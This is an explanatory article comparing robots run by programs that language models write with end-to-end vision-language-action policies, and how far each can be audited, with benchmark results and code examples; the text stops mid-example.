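# Robot control through code written by language models, and how far that code can be audited

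## How a language model controls a robot by writing a program

A language model can control a robot by writing a program. The program calls ready-made functions that find objects in camera images, plan movements and drive the arm. Its text determines which functions run, in what order and with what numbers. Engineers have written robot programs by hand for decades, and since 2022 researchers have also had language models write them from requests in ordinary language.

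The main alternative to having a language model write a program is an *end-to-end policy*, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The best-known kind is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which developers make by taking a network that already handles images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Either approach can stack cubes or clear a table. The difference matters to anyone who must decide whether a robot is safe to switch on, or find out why it dropped a glass, because they can read a program, but reading a policy's millions or billions of numerical weights does not reveal what the robot will do.

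### From an instruction to the motors through a program

Suppose someone says "stack the red cube on the green cube" to a robot arm at a table. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text; Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, used a commercial Google service for this in their demonstrations. The text goes to the language model together with a description of the functions that the program may call. These functions are the *primitives*. The model might reply with this program:

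```python
rx, ry, rz, r_yaw = get_pose("red cube")
gx, gy, gz, g_yaw = get_pose("green cube")
red_h, green_h = get_height("red cube"), get_height("green cube")
open_gripper()
move_to(rx, ry, rz + 0.15, r_yaw)         # above the red cube
move_to(rx, ry, rz, r_yaw)                # down to its centre
close_gripper()
move_to(rx, ry, rz + 0.15, r_yaw)         # lift
target_z = gz + green_h / 2 + red_h / 2
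move_to(gx, gy, target_z + 0.15, g_yaw)   # above the green cube
move_to(gx, gy, target_z, g_yaw)          # lower
open_gripper()
```

Here `get_pose` returns the position of an object's centre in metres, with z pointing up, and the object's rotation angle. `move_to` moves the point between the fingertips to a given position and angle, with the gripper pointing down.

The *harness*, the software around the language model, runs these lines in order. `get_pose` uses a neural network to mark the pixels that belong to the red cube and a depth camera to measure how far away they are, then converts the result to a position relative to the robot's base. `move_to` uses a solver to calculate the joint angles that would put the gripper at the target, and the arm's controller drives the motors to those angles. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for models that program robots,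 supplies primitives of these kinds. Its segmentation network finds the object that a phrase describes, and its kinematics solver handles the joints. The program therefore contains no motor commands, but the functions it calls can run neural networks. A network that a program calls in this way is a *learned component*.

A reader can check the line that computes `target_z` by hand. If both cubes are 4 centimetres tall and the table is at height zero, the green cube's centre is at 0.02 metres, and `target_z` is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.06 metres. The red cube's centre should therefore stop 6 centimetres above the table, with its underside on the green cube's top. A reader can also see that the program measures positions only at the start. If somebody moves the green cube after the third line, the arm will release the red cube above the green cube's old position.

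Correct logic does not guarantee that `get_pose` will return the right numbers when the program runs. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model on this task by trial and error. The program they print from it computes the height from the two half-heights, as above. On a real arm, the trained model stacked the cubes in 19 of 25 attempts, compared with 21 for code written by human experts.

### The same instruction through an end-to-end policy

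Google DeepMind's RT-2 shows the older form of policy output. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained vision-language models to respond to a camera image and an instruction with *action tokens* instead of words. Each response describes one small step: whether to end the episode, how far to move the gripper along three axes and rotate it about three axes, and how far to extend the fingers. The researchers divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, and the token for that quantity is the bin number. If one axis spans 10 centimetres, a bin covers about 0.4 millimetres. Software converts the bins back into a displacement, the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest model, with 55 billion parameters, ran at one to three cycles a second.

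An inspector reading the log of such a policy sees images and rows of integers. Brohan and colleagues give the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which has seven numbers although their format calls for eight. The error is easy to miss because the integers are unlabeled.

Many newer policies skip the bins and produce *action chunks*, meaning a whole series of future commands at once, as ordinary decimal numbers. The policy of Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, receives two or three images, the instruction and the current joint angles, and puts out the next 50 actions. It can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. The network does not compute the chunk in one go. It starts from a block of random numbers and corrects the block in ten small steps, each of the form

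new chunk = old chunk + 0.1 × v(old chunk, observation),

where v is the correction that the network has learned to predict. *ScaleVLA* (2026) sets out how such a network learns v. The developers take a recorded demonstration A and random noise ε, mix them as (1 − τ)ε + τA for some τ between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. That model has 552 billion parameters and needs only four correction steps, for chunks of 16 commands on a standard simulated benchmark. The size of these networks is one reason for chunking: a single pass through the large model then serves many control steps. The price, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), is that robots typically execute a chunk without looking again until it ends, or average overlapping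 chunks to reduce jitter.

A chunk of 50 actions, with seven numbers per action, uses 350 numbers to describe one second of motion. An inspector can plot the path and check it against limits on speed and reach, but can't tell from the numbers why the gripper opens at the thirty-eighth action, or whether it would also have opened there over a blue cube. The practical way to find out is to run the policy on other images and see what it does.

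Some recent policies output a little text along with actions. The policy in *RoboQuest* (2026) first predicts its current subtask in words, then uses those words to predict the next 20 actions, which cover one second. An inspector can read the words as a running caption to the motion. Training pairs captions with matching movements, but the robot does not execute the caption as it would a line of code, so it can move in a way that the caption does not describe.

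### Code as Policies

Before language models wrote programs for robots, they were used to choose the robots' actions. In Google's SayCan, from 2022, the model picked one trained skill at a time from a list. Moving a can "a bit to the right" therefore required a skill trained for that kind of movement. Liang and colleagues, also at Google, removed this requirement by having the model write code for the measuring, arithmetic and movement.

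Their method starts with a prompt that contains two kinds of material. *Hints* are import lines that name the available primitives. *Examples* are commands in the form of code comments, each with the code that carries it out. A shortened prompt in this style, for the cubes, would be:

```python
from robot import get_pose, put_first_on_second
# put the blue block in the yellow bowl.
put_first_on_second("blue block", "yellow bowl")
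# stack the red cube on the green cube.
```

The last line of the prompt is the new command, and the model continues the text from there. The model gets no training for the robot, only the examples in the prompt. The researchers used OpenAI's Codex, a code-writing model of the time, and always took its most likely output rather than sampling at random. The harness briefly screened that output for dangerous Python constructs, then executed it.

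The primitives for tabletop work included functions for an object's position, outline and colour, and one for pick-and-place, `put_first_on_second`. With that function, the twelve-line stacking program shrinks to one line, because a person has already written the approach, grasp, lift and release into the function. This helps if the person tested the function well, but an inspector who reads only the generated line cannot tell how the robot will move.

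The model may also call functions that do not exist. For example, when asked for blocks above a certain area, it may call a function such as `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th` without defining it. The harness parses the program into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and looks for undefined functions. It prompts the model to write each one, checks the new code for further undefined functions, and repeats until none remain. In the published example, the model needed the area of an object's bounding box and had only a primitive named `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`, whose return value the prompt did not specify. The model correctly inferred from the name that the primitive returns two corners of the box, but code based on a wrong inference would have looked just as orderly.

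Part of the logic can stay in English. A generated program may contain a call such as `parse_obj("the left most block")`, which passes the phrase to a second prompt that specializes in picking out objects. The project page of *Code as Policies* describes the whole system as a set of specialized prompts that generated code joins through such calls. This makes inspection harder, because the main program can be complete and correct while the rule that selects the object exists only as a phrase until the model writes code for it.

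These programs differ from a fixed list of steps mainly in that they can contain feedback loops. When the model was told to keep moving a red block to the right, 5 centimetres at a time, while it was left of a blue bowl, it wrote a `while` loop that measures both positions again on every pass. The prompt contained no example of such a loop. The stacking program above could use a similar loop to check the green cube's position again before the release.

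Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with coloured blocks and bowls, running 50 trials per task. They compared it with a planner that wrote its steps in English and with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On multi-step tasks with new wording and new objects, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials, the English planner in 64% and CLIPort in none. On tasks that demand exact placement, such as setting blocks in a diagonal line, the programs succeeded in 62% of trials with new wording and objects and CLIPort in almost none, while the English planner could not express the tasks. On familiar placement tasks, CLIPort succeeded in 97% of trials and the programs in 89%. A separate test suggests that code helped because the computer does the arithmetic. The model answered 98% of questions about positions and distances correctly by writing code and 58% by reasoning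 step by step in prose.

Writing missing functions one by one also raised the best model's pass rate on 37 robotics programming problems from 81% to 95%. Those scores come from running code against unit tests, however, and the task results above come from simulation. For the real arms and the kitchen robot, the paper includes demonstrations without success rates, which show that the method works on hardware but give little evidence of how often.

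The researchers reported several limits. A program can use only what the perception functions can describe, and no function of the time could judge whether a movement was "bumpy". Commands much longer or more complex than the examples in the prompt tended to fail. The model could not handle "build a house with the blocks", for instance, because the prompt had no example of a three-dimensional structure. Many failures on real robots came from inaccurate detections, and one detector found blocks more reliably under the word "square" than under "block". The method assumed that every instruction was feasible and could not tell beforehand whether a program would be correct. In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, a post on Google's research blog, Liang and Zeng (2022) warned that a program may cause unintended behaviour on physical hardware unless someone checks each one by hand. They suggested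 bounding the primitives, but added that more work was needed to make new combinations of safe primitives equally safe.

### Assertions, and a person who evaluates the code

At about the same time, *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) also used a model to complete Python code. The prompt imports the permitted actions, lists the objects in the room and shows a few complete example programs. The paper's main addition is the assertion, which checks that a condition holds before the next action and runs a recovery step if it does not. For example, before the robot grabs the salmon, the program checks that the robot is close to it and runs `find` first if it is not.

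In VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores, the full method with the language model GPT-3 achieved a success rate of 34%. Without the assertions it reached 28%, and with a prompt in plain English it completed no tasks. About 84% of the actions in the generated programs were executable, but only a third of the runs reached their goal, so a program that runs without errors gives an inspector only weak evidence that the robot did the job. The assertions were also less strict than they appear in the code, because in the simulator a language model decided whether each one held from a text description of the scene. On the real arm, Singh and colleagues left the assertions out, citing real-world uncertainty.

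*ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023) turned the approach into a procedure for engineers. They first define a library of high-level functions, then write a prompt that states the goal and lists the functions the model may use. A person evaluates the resulting code, by reading it or by running it in simulation, and sends corrections back in plain language. The code goes onto the robot only after these steps.

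Most of their design rules concern the library and the prompt. Function names should describe what the functions do, because the model reasons from the names. The prompt should explain the functions' inputs and outputs and state the objective, the constraints, the surroundings and the robot's current state. When a test prompt listed function names without explaining them, the model made up arguments, including an undefined constant, `EGGS_LOCATION`. Tags around the code, questions and explanations let software separate them.

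The procedure depends on a person to keep it safe. In one simulated exercise, the model wrote code to steer a drone around obstacles towards a goal. The user pointed out that the drone had to face the goal again after each step, and then that the step ignored the drone's actual heading. The model corrected both errors, but the printed code has another fault that the user's remarks did not address. When an obstacle is near, a loop is meant to turn the drone 30 degrees at a time until the way is clear. The loop adds 30 to a stored heading that never changes, so the drone turns once and then stays at that angle for as long as the obstacle remains. Anyone could find this fault by reading the code, but nobody did in the printed exchange. Vemprala and colleagues themselves warn against giving such tools full control of a robot, especially where safety is at stake.

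Later systems varied what the program produces. In VoxPoser, for example, the program builds a three-dimensional map of values for a motion planner to follow. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex began to work in robot environments, most of them simulated, in 2026. Such an agent writes a program, runs it, examines the failure, edits the code and runs it again, so a human reviewer may see only the last of many drafts.

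### What it means to audit a robot program

An audit of a robot has to determine what an inspector can establish before the run, what a person or an automated system can stop during it, and what an investigator can reconstruct afterwards.

Someone reading the stacking program before it runs can see that the gripper closes once and opens twice, first at the start and then over the green cube. If the arm is already holding something, the first opening will drop it. Every position the program commands comes from the two measured poses, the two measured heights and a fixed clearance of 15 centimetres. Developers cannot read such facts from the weights of a VLA, so they have to estimate its behaviour from many trial runs. The program's text does not show how accurate `get_pose` is or whether a hand will be in the way when the arm swings across.

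During the run, every movement goes through a call to `move_to`, so the harness can compare each target with a permitted region and refuse the call before the arm moves. It can check an action chunk in much the same way, since limits on position and speed apply to any stream of commands. With a program, the check can also take into account that the arm has just closed on the red cube and that the next call will release it. A chunk contains only the coordinates and the state of the gripper.

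After a run, the program's text alone is not enough to explain what happened, because the values in `gx` and `gy` came from a camera at one particular moment. A harness can record an *execution trace* by logging each call with its arguments, its return values and the images taken around that time. If the red cube fell, the trace can show whether `get_pose` reported the green cube's position 3 centimetres off or the program computed the wrong height. For a policy of the π0 type, an investigator could keep the images, the joint angles, the chunks and the random numbers from which each chunk began, and recompute the same motion exactly. That would confirm what the network produced but would not explain why it produced it.

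## Choosing between a program and an end-to-end policy

End-to-end policies such as VLAs leave an inspector little to read, but they react quickly, and demonstrations can teach them movements that programmers find hard to code. They are not replacing robot programs, however. A program suits a robot whose tasks will change after installation or that must obey a rule somebody can state, while a policy suits a fixed task that people can demonstrate many times. Several of the strongest systems of 2026 combine the two, and others let a large model choose every movement and keep no program.

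Researchers are pursuing both programs and end-to-end policies. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of 77 systems, treats VLAs and code-writing agents as the two dominant approaches to robot learning. Li and colleagues note that the survey compared families of techniques on six criteria and found that none was best on all six. In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) counted papers in which a general-purpose AI agent operates the robot through code, tools or direct commands. At the start of 2026, roughly one new robotics paper in a hundred was of this kind. By October the share had reached 4.5%.

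Companies also publish designs of both kinds. In Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, a separate reasoning model uses a VLA as a tool and instructs it in ordinary language. NVIDIA researchers lead work on an agent that writes programs, and Apple has published an agent that commands the arm directly. *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at the robotics company Robotera, makes the usual case for a fast policy, which is that a model large enough to judge and correct its own movements is slow at every step, including those a small policy would have got right.

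### New goals on LIBERO-PRO

Much of the published evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, LIBERO, a collection of tabletop tasks with recorded demonstrations. The best VLAs now succeed in more than 95% of its trials. LIBERO-PRO tests whether they learned anything beyond the recorded cases by changing the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings or the task itself. When the task changes, the scene stays the same but the goal is new. In one case, the robot in the demonstrations opens the middle drawer of a cabinet, but in the test it has to open the bottom drawer.

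The first results under new goals seemed to strongly favour programs. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three VLAs with two program-writing systems on 30 such tasks. π0 and the widely used open model OpenVLA never succeeded, and π0's successor, π0.5, succeeded in 1% of trials. CaP-Agent0, an agent from the CaP-X project that writes a fresh program for each trial and can retry, succeeded in 16%. The paper's own system, also called ASPIRE, succeeded in 67%. Its coding agent practises on a few layouts of each task and uses the execution trace of every failed run to repair the program, which is then tested on 50 new layouts.

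*Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on new goals. For each goal, the agent received recordings of two old tasks, neither of which showed that goal, and could practise on 15 starting layouts. It then had to produce a *frozen program*, one that runs without further changes by a model. These programs succeeded in 1,435 of 1,500 trials (96%). Without any recordings, the agent's programs still succeeded in 1,409.

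### An instruction taken from the file name

The VLAs scored near zero because they were given the wrong instructions, not because they generalized poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that the official LIBERO-PRO evaluation takes a policy's instruction from the name of the task file. When a task is changed, its file contains the new instruction but keeps the old name, so the policy receives the old instruction. In the drawer example, a policy that opened the middle drawer as instructed would fail, because the judge would check the bottom one.

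Wang and colleagues ran the test again with the sentence that matched the goal. Their copy of π0.5, trained on the four standard LIBERO suites, now succeeded in 11.2% to 60.6% of trials, depending on the suite. X-VLA, a weaker policy, reached between 0% and 18%. For the three suites that all these studies share, the success rates under new goals are:

| System | Object | Goal | Spatial | Average |
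|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as Lu and colleagues report it | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| π0.5, matching instruction (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | 24% | 61% | 37% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 18% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 45% | 60% | 67% |

With the right instruction, π0.5 beats CaP-Agent0 on every suite and matches ASPIRE on Spatial. *RHO* (2026), which presents a system that develops programs in advance, concluded from CaP-X's old VLA figures that π0.5 does not generalize. That conclusion also needs revising. RHO's programs succeeded in 45% of 3,000 trials with moved objects or new goals, while the rerun π0.5 averages 39% over the same two kinds of change, or 48% when its training includes a fifth suite. One part of RHO's criticism does not depend on the instruction. When objects moved, the older π0.5 runs nearly always succeeded for a few items, such as the barbecue sauce,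 and nearly always failed for most others.

The rerun does not isolate the effect of the file name, because Wang and colleagues also used a different copy of π0.5. When objects in the Spatial suite moved and the instruction stayed the same, their copy succeeded in 64% of trials, compared with 20% in the published results. The file name cannot explain that gap, so some of the improvement under new goals probably also comes from their copy's training.

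Preparation differed even more. ASPIRE and Encore practised on the new goal before the test, whereas π0.5 had no practice on it. In Encore's practice runs under new goals, the agent's first drafts succeeded 53% of the time when it had recordings of the old tasks and 2% when it had none, which shows how much the practice mattered. Programs did well here largely because an agent could rewrite them for the new goal, which took about half an hour per task. That helps someone who must adapt a robot, but it is different from handling an unfamiliar request immediately.

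A test on longer tasks gives a rough idea of how the two approaches perform without practice. ASPIRE succeeded in 38% of trials with new goals when it had repair notes from 90 other tasks, the LIBERO-90 suite, and in 9% without them. The rerun π0.5 succeeded in 11%, and in 50% once its training included demonstrations of LIBERO-90. The comparison is still loose because the policy had also seen demonstrations of the original long tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that programs are inherently better at handling new goals.

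The language model that writes the program matters at least as much. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averages 99% across all 80 tasks with moved objects or new goals. Kang and colleagues reran ASPIRE on Claude Opus 5, the model behind their own system, Encore. ASPIRE reached 89.3% over three suites and Encore reached 96.3%, though the two systems gave their agents different tools. Current program-writing systems therefore have a clear lead over VLAs under new goals, which the early ones lacked. Li and colleagues note that the comparisons between programs and VLAs leave out three of LIBERO-PRO's changes: new objects, new wording and new surroundings. The VLAs' performance stayed largely stable with new objects and new wording, but the paraphrased instructions never reached the models, again because of the file names.

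### Trained tasks and speed

VLAs used to clearly outperform programs on tasks with demonstrations. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on eight LIBERO tasks in which a fine-tuned OpenVLA averaged 65%, a model trained to write robot code 52%, and Code as Policies 15%. That lead has almost disappeared in simulation. Encore's frozen programs succeed in 98.6% of trials on 30 unchanged LIBERO tasks, and Wang and colleagues measured 98.5% for the VLA π0.5 on the three suites those tasks come from.

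Policies remain much faster than agents that consult a large model while the robot works. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) measured a median of 197 seconds per attempt for such an agent on a real arm, and 38 seconds for the VLA that the agent called for grasping. The arm stood still while the model computed, and the benchmark did not count this waiting against the time limit, so the success rate does not reflect the delay. The delay may not matter for sorting screws, but a drone cannot stop in mid-air to wait.

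Frozen programs, which run without the model, avoid most of the delay. Li and colleagues describe RAX, a system whose agent explores a task and then submits a program that runs alone. On one simulated task, the time spent generating actions fell from 17 minutes in the first successful exploration to about 6 seconds per run. In another project, frozen programs on two real arms succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, with average times between one and just over two minutes. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose an end-to-end policy over a model that reasons during the run, but a weaker reason to choose one over a frozen program.

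The two approaches also require different preparation. For SO-101 Bench, Hickok fine-tuned each policy on 3,629 demonstrations, or 18.5 hours of remote-controlled movement, with a budget of 36 hours on four data-centre GPUs. A coding agent instead needs practice runs, which can take a long time on hardware. In one record that Li and colleagues cite, agents on a station with two real arms took 1.5 to 45 hours to succeed for the first time, depending on the task, but still had no working program for plugging in a network cable after 240 hours.

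Language models can make simple software tasks on an unfamiliar robot much faster. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees without robotics expertise worked in two teams to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls, and the team with access to the model Claude took about half as long as the other. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise in *Project Fetch: Phase two* with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. It finished the four subtasks that both teams had completed, such as connecting to the dog's sensors, in under 10 minutes, compared with 181 and 361 minutes for the teams. But its programs could not nudge the ball back to the start because they corrected the dog's movements too crudely. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the problem was the model's code rather than programming as a method.

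### Contact-heavy work and explicit constraints

The ball is a mild case of a wider problem. When a robot inserts a plug or folds cloth, small errors in force and angle determine whether it succeeds, and a program has to specify in advance how to react to them. For a long time this was the best argument for learned policies. Lu and colleagues tested ASPIRE on a simulated task in which an arm must fit a nut over a peg. Its programs succeeded in 9% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% with Opus 5.5, using the same robot functions and test layouts. The test didn't include a VLA, so the result weakens this objection to programs but doesn't show that they outperform learned policies.

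Programs have had mixed results on contact tasks. Encore's programs failed every trial on six simulated tasks that need precise contact, including plugging in a charger and hanging mugs. Li and colleagues report that RAX later reached 94% on the charger when its agent could explore the task for eight episodes instead of four, but stayed below 40% on the mugs however long it explored. They also describe a study on a real arm in which programs that could read force measurements opened a drawer in 10 of 10 trials and turned a door handle in 10 of 10. Without the force data, the same model and skills opened the drawer in 4 trials and turned the handle in 1. A builder cannot predict performance on contact tasks from the choice between program and policy alone, because the model and the available primitives change the results so much.

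Systems with explicit rules have an advantage when the constraints can be written down. In a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, SafeHarness left obstacles undisturbed in 91.9% of trials, compared with 17.1% for π0.5. The protection came from checks in the harness. Agents with the same skills but without those checks left obstacles undisturbed in only 34% to 44% of trials. Writing a program gives a designer convenient places to put such checks, but the designer still has to write them.

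### Programs that call a policy

A builder can also let a program decide what happens and leave the movements to a VLA. RoboDuo works this way with two VLAs, one trained on whole tasks and the other on short steps such as grasping or placing. A shortened program in its style would be:

```python
task = "put the bowl in the drawer"
vla_execute_fulltask(task)
if not is_task_complete(task):
    steps = [("move_to_and_grasp black_bowl", "the bowl is grasped"),
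             ("place_and_release black_bowl in drawer", "the bowl is in the drawer")]
    for instruction, goal in steps:
        tries = 0
        while not is_task_complete(goal) and tries < 3:
            vla_execute_atomic(instruction)
            tries += 1
```

Here `is_task_complete` is itself a neural network that takes the camera images as input. The program makes one attempt at the whole task and then, if needed, at most three attempts at each step. A reader can also see that this version goes on to the placing step with an empty gripper if all three grasps fail. The code does not specify how the arm approaches the bowl.

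Across eight LIBERO-PRO conditions, this kind of wrapper raised the average success of π0.5 from 32% to 39%. On a real two-armed robot that had to put four pieces of fruit in a basket, success rose from 11 to 16 of 30 trials. The method mainly helps with attempts that would otherwise narrowly fail. X-VLA gained almost nothing in conditions where it had always failed, because retrying doesn't help when neither network has the necessary skill.

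Harness VLA, the best-known hybrid, is less of a program than this. Its language model issues one structured call at a time, either to a frozen VLA or to conventional motion functions, and sees the result before choosing the next. According to Li and colleagues, the VLA alone averaged 50% success over eight LIBERO-PRO conditions. The hybrid reached 82% with Anthropic's Claude Code as planner and 93% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenRUA, a coding agent that uses no VLA, reached 87% in the same conditions, so the hybrid beat it only with GPT-6 Astra. On unchanged LIBERO tasks, the hybrid did no better than a VLA (96% against 97%). *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) isolates the planner's contribution by training only the planner, with reinforcement learning, and keeping the harness and the VLA fixed. This raised success by 2 to 7 percentage points under every kind of disturbance in a related benchmark.

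These systems are weakest when handing over from one skill to the next. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, a VLA succeeded in 96.5% of attempts at a picking skill when it started from a suitable position. When an agent chained such skills into ten household tasks, the robot made only 19.5% of the planned progress on average, because one skill often left the scene in a state that the next had not been trained on. A system called BATON checks whether the scene is ready before it calls each skill. Using the same VLA and language model as Harness VLA, it raised success on long tasks from 23% to 64%.

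Hickok's SO-101 Bench compares the main options. Its robot is a cheap 3D-printed arm that must drop household objects into a bin or place them next to, between or up against others. Hickok tested each option on the same 60 simulated episodes. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 21 when it commanded the gripper through direct tool calls, in 40 when it wrote Python code to locate objects and compute movements, and in 51 when that code called a VLA, Galaxea 0.5, to do the grasping. The VLA alone succeeded in 32.

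With tool calls, the model completed only one of 24 bin episodes, which depend on good grasps. Writing code for perception and geometry let it grasp objects, and adding the VLA made its grasps reliable. The policies were weakest in episodes of the full benchmark where the robot must turn an object to fit it into a tight gap. The hybrid succeeded in 75% of these episodes, and no policy exceeded 17%.

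The tool calls ran in a different harness from the code, so the harness may account for part of the increase from 21 to 40. Half of the 60 episodes were ones that nine learned policies had mostly failed, which puts the VLA at a disadvantage. Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in 93% of the easy half and 13% of the hard half. On all 916 episodes, the hybrid succeeded in 83% and the VLA in 61%, a smaller but still large gap. On the real arm, the hybrid succeeded in 29 of 45 trials and the VLA in 24. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

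### Models that choose every movement

The tool-call condition belongs to a growing class of systems in which a frontier model controls the robot from start to finish. In *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), each call sends lists of numbers. A value of 1.0 stands for a movement of 5 centimetres or a rotation of half a radian, so 0.4 along one axis moves the gripper 2 centimetres. The gripper opens at −1 and closes at +1. The model can look at the new camera image before choosing the next numbers.

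Such control worked poorly until recently and now beats many trained policies. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's version, AMP1, in which the model looks at images, runs short pieces of code and commands the arm directly. On 12 real tasks, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, while two learned policies succeeded in 49 and 30. Only AMP1 could clear the robot's error state after a collision and carry on, but it still succeeded in 94 trials without that help, so its lead does not depend on the unequal rule. Its successful trials took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of model reasoning, compared with 44 and 62 seconds for the learned policies. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that this is not yet practical, but argue that the same is true of a fast policy that fails half its tasks.

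In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue against programs fixed in advance. They point out that after a failed insertion, a robot may need a closer look, a new estimate of the angle or a different approach, and that a programmer cannot write rules for every such case beforehand. Their agent writes and revises code while the robot works. It succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight real-world task configurations, including dice turning and throwing at a target. Assembling four pairs of parts took 37 minutes and about $17 in model fees per successful trial. A version that groups several operations into one request cut this to under 8 minutes and $4.

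Other evidence supports their point about revision. Li and colleagues cite a study in which agents had the same tools but differed in when they chose their actions. A program written in advance succeeded in 24% of trials, while agents that chose again after each result succeeded in 56%. However, that program was written without practice runs, unlike the programs in ASPIRE and Encore.

An agent can stay in control of the robot and still use code. In a comparison on 700 simulated tasks, an agent that wrote code succeeded in 72%, while one that made tool calls succeeded in 63% and cost more than twice as much on the tasks where both succeeded. Time pressure also favors code. In a further study that Li and colleagues describe, agents could choose their own method. They controlled the robot directly in 61% of attempts when the simulation paused for them and they had only the robot's sensors, but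 used a program in 97% when the simulation kept running.

### What each choice leaves for an auditor

| Choice | Readable before the run | Recordable during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen program | The control logic, apart from what happens inside learned components | Each call, with its arguments and results |
| Program that calls a VLA | When the VLA runs, with which instruction, and how often it may retry | The same calls, plus the VLA's images and action numbers |
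| Model that chooses every movement | The task prompt, the available tools and their limits | Tool calls, images, and any code or explanation the model wrote |
| End-to-end policy | The training data and earlier test results | Images, instruction and action numbers |

A frozen program gives an auditor the most to inspect. In Encore's program for the bottom drawer, the robot tilts its open gripper 20 degrees below horizontal, rests the fingertips on the handle and pulls. It then checks how far the drawer has come out, and pulls again if the distance is less than 12 centimetres. An auditor can read the code to find out what would happen with a drawer only 10 centimetres deep, without moving the robot. The test results, 50 successes in 50 trials, also apply to the program used in later runs, because its code does not change.

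If the program hands the pull to a VLA, the auditor can still read in the code when the pull begins and what check follows it, but not the angle or path. If a VLA handles the whole task, there is no written check to read either. The auditor then has to rely on trials and check whether they resemble the intended use, since the same policy can succeed in 93% of easy episodes and 13% of hard ones.

When a model chooses every movement, an auditor has no finished plan to inspect. Jia and colleagues start each trial of their main test with a fresh workspace, so the agent may write different code each time it attempts the same task. An auditor can read the limits that the robot's controller enforces and study the logs of earlier runs. But those logs are only a sample of behaviour, like test results for a VLA, and a change of model can make them obsolete. In the same AMP1 harness, the success rate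 on a set of 120 simulated tasks was 83% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 52% with the smaller Haiku 5.5.

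## Choosing the language and the functions a program may use

The language a model must use and the functions it can call determine what an auditor can learn from a frozen program. The options range from choosing skills from a short menu to writing any Python in a terminal on the robot's computer. A narrow language lets a checker prove things about every possible program before any runs, but it also rules out some programs that would have worked. This trade-off is often worthwhile for weaker models. The strongest models now succeed with very few restrictions, so the main reason to restrict them is to make their programs easier to audit.

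### What a checker can decide

A *static check* examines a program's text without running it. Some questions are easy to settle for every program, such as whether the brackets match. Others have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A similar argument rules out perfect checkers for almost any question about what programs do when they run. Suppose somebody had a function `never_opens_gripper` that always finishes and is right about every program. Then anyone could write:

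```python
def contrary():
    if never_opens_gripper(contrary):
        open_gripper()
```

If the checker returns "true" for this program, the program opens the gripper. If it returns "false", the program ends without opening it. Either answer is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

Nobody needs to run this program on a robot, and checkers handle many ordinary programs well. But any checker for general Python must fail on some programs, by running forever, returning "unknown" or giving a wrong answer. A cautious builder rejects any program that gets "unknown", which rules out some harmless ones.

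Restricting the language avoids the problem. Suppose every loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds, no function may call itself, even indirectly, and every primitive returns within a time limit. Then every program finishes, and a checker can calculate the largest possible number of movements from the program's text. For example, a loop that contains two movements and runs for at most three rounds makes at most six movements. The checker is not a function in this language, so nobody can write `contrary` there.

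Typed arguments do the same for values. If a function accepts only "a height in metres between 0 and 0.6", the checker can reject a call that passes 150 because the model used millimetres. The checker can also work out the range of a calculated value. The cube-stacking program sets `target_z` to `gz + green_h / 2 + red_h / 2`. If the measured centre heights always lie between 0 and 0.3 metres and the cubes are 0.02 to 0.1 metres tall, `target_z` lies between 0.02 and 0.4 metres. The program's highest target is 15 centimetres above `target_z`, so it never exceeds 0.55 metres. The harness has to enforce the assumed ranges whenever `get_pose` and `get_height` return a value.

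Even then, checking a program can take too long, because each yes-or-no test can double the number of routes through it, so 20 tests can produce about a million routes.

### From a menu of skills to a terminal

The most restricted option is a fixed menu of tools. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave language models thirteen, including one that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The model chooses one tool and its arguments, sees the result and chooses again. There is no program to check in advance, but whatever holds for every tool also holds for every sequence of them. For example, if no tool moves the arm faster than half a metre per second, no sequence will. If the model writes out the whole sequence beforehand, a checker can also inspect the order of the tool calls.

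Behavior trees and state machines add decisions to the menu. Both are established in robotics: *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) examined their use in open-source projects built on the Robot Operating System (ROS). In a behavior tree, the leaves are skills and tests. Each returns success, failure or, while a movement is still under way, "running". The inner nodes determine which leaf comes next. Here is the cube-stacking task in Python, with skills that return true or false:

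```python
def stack():
    for attempt in range(3):
        if grasp("red cube") and is_holding("red cube"):
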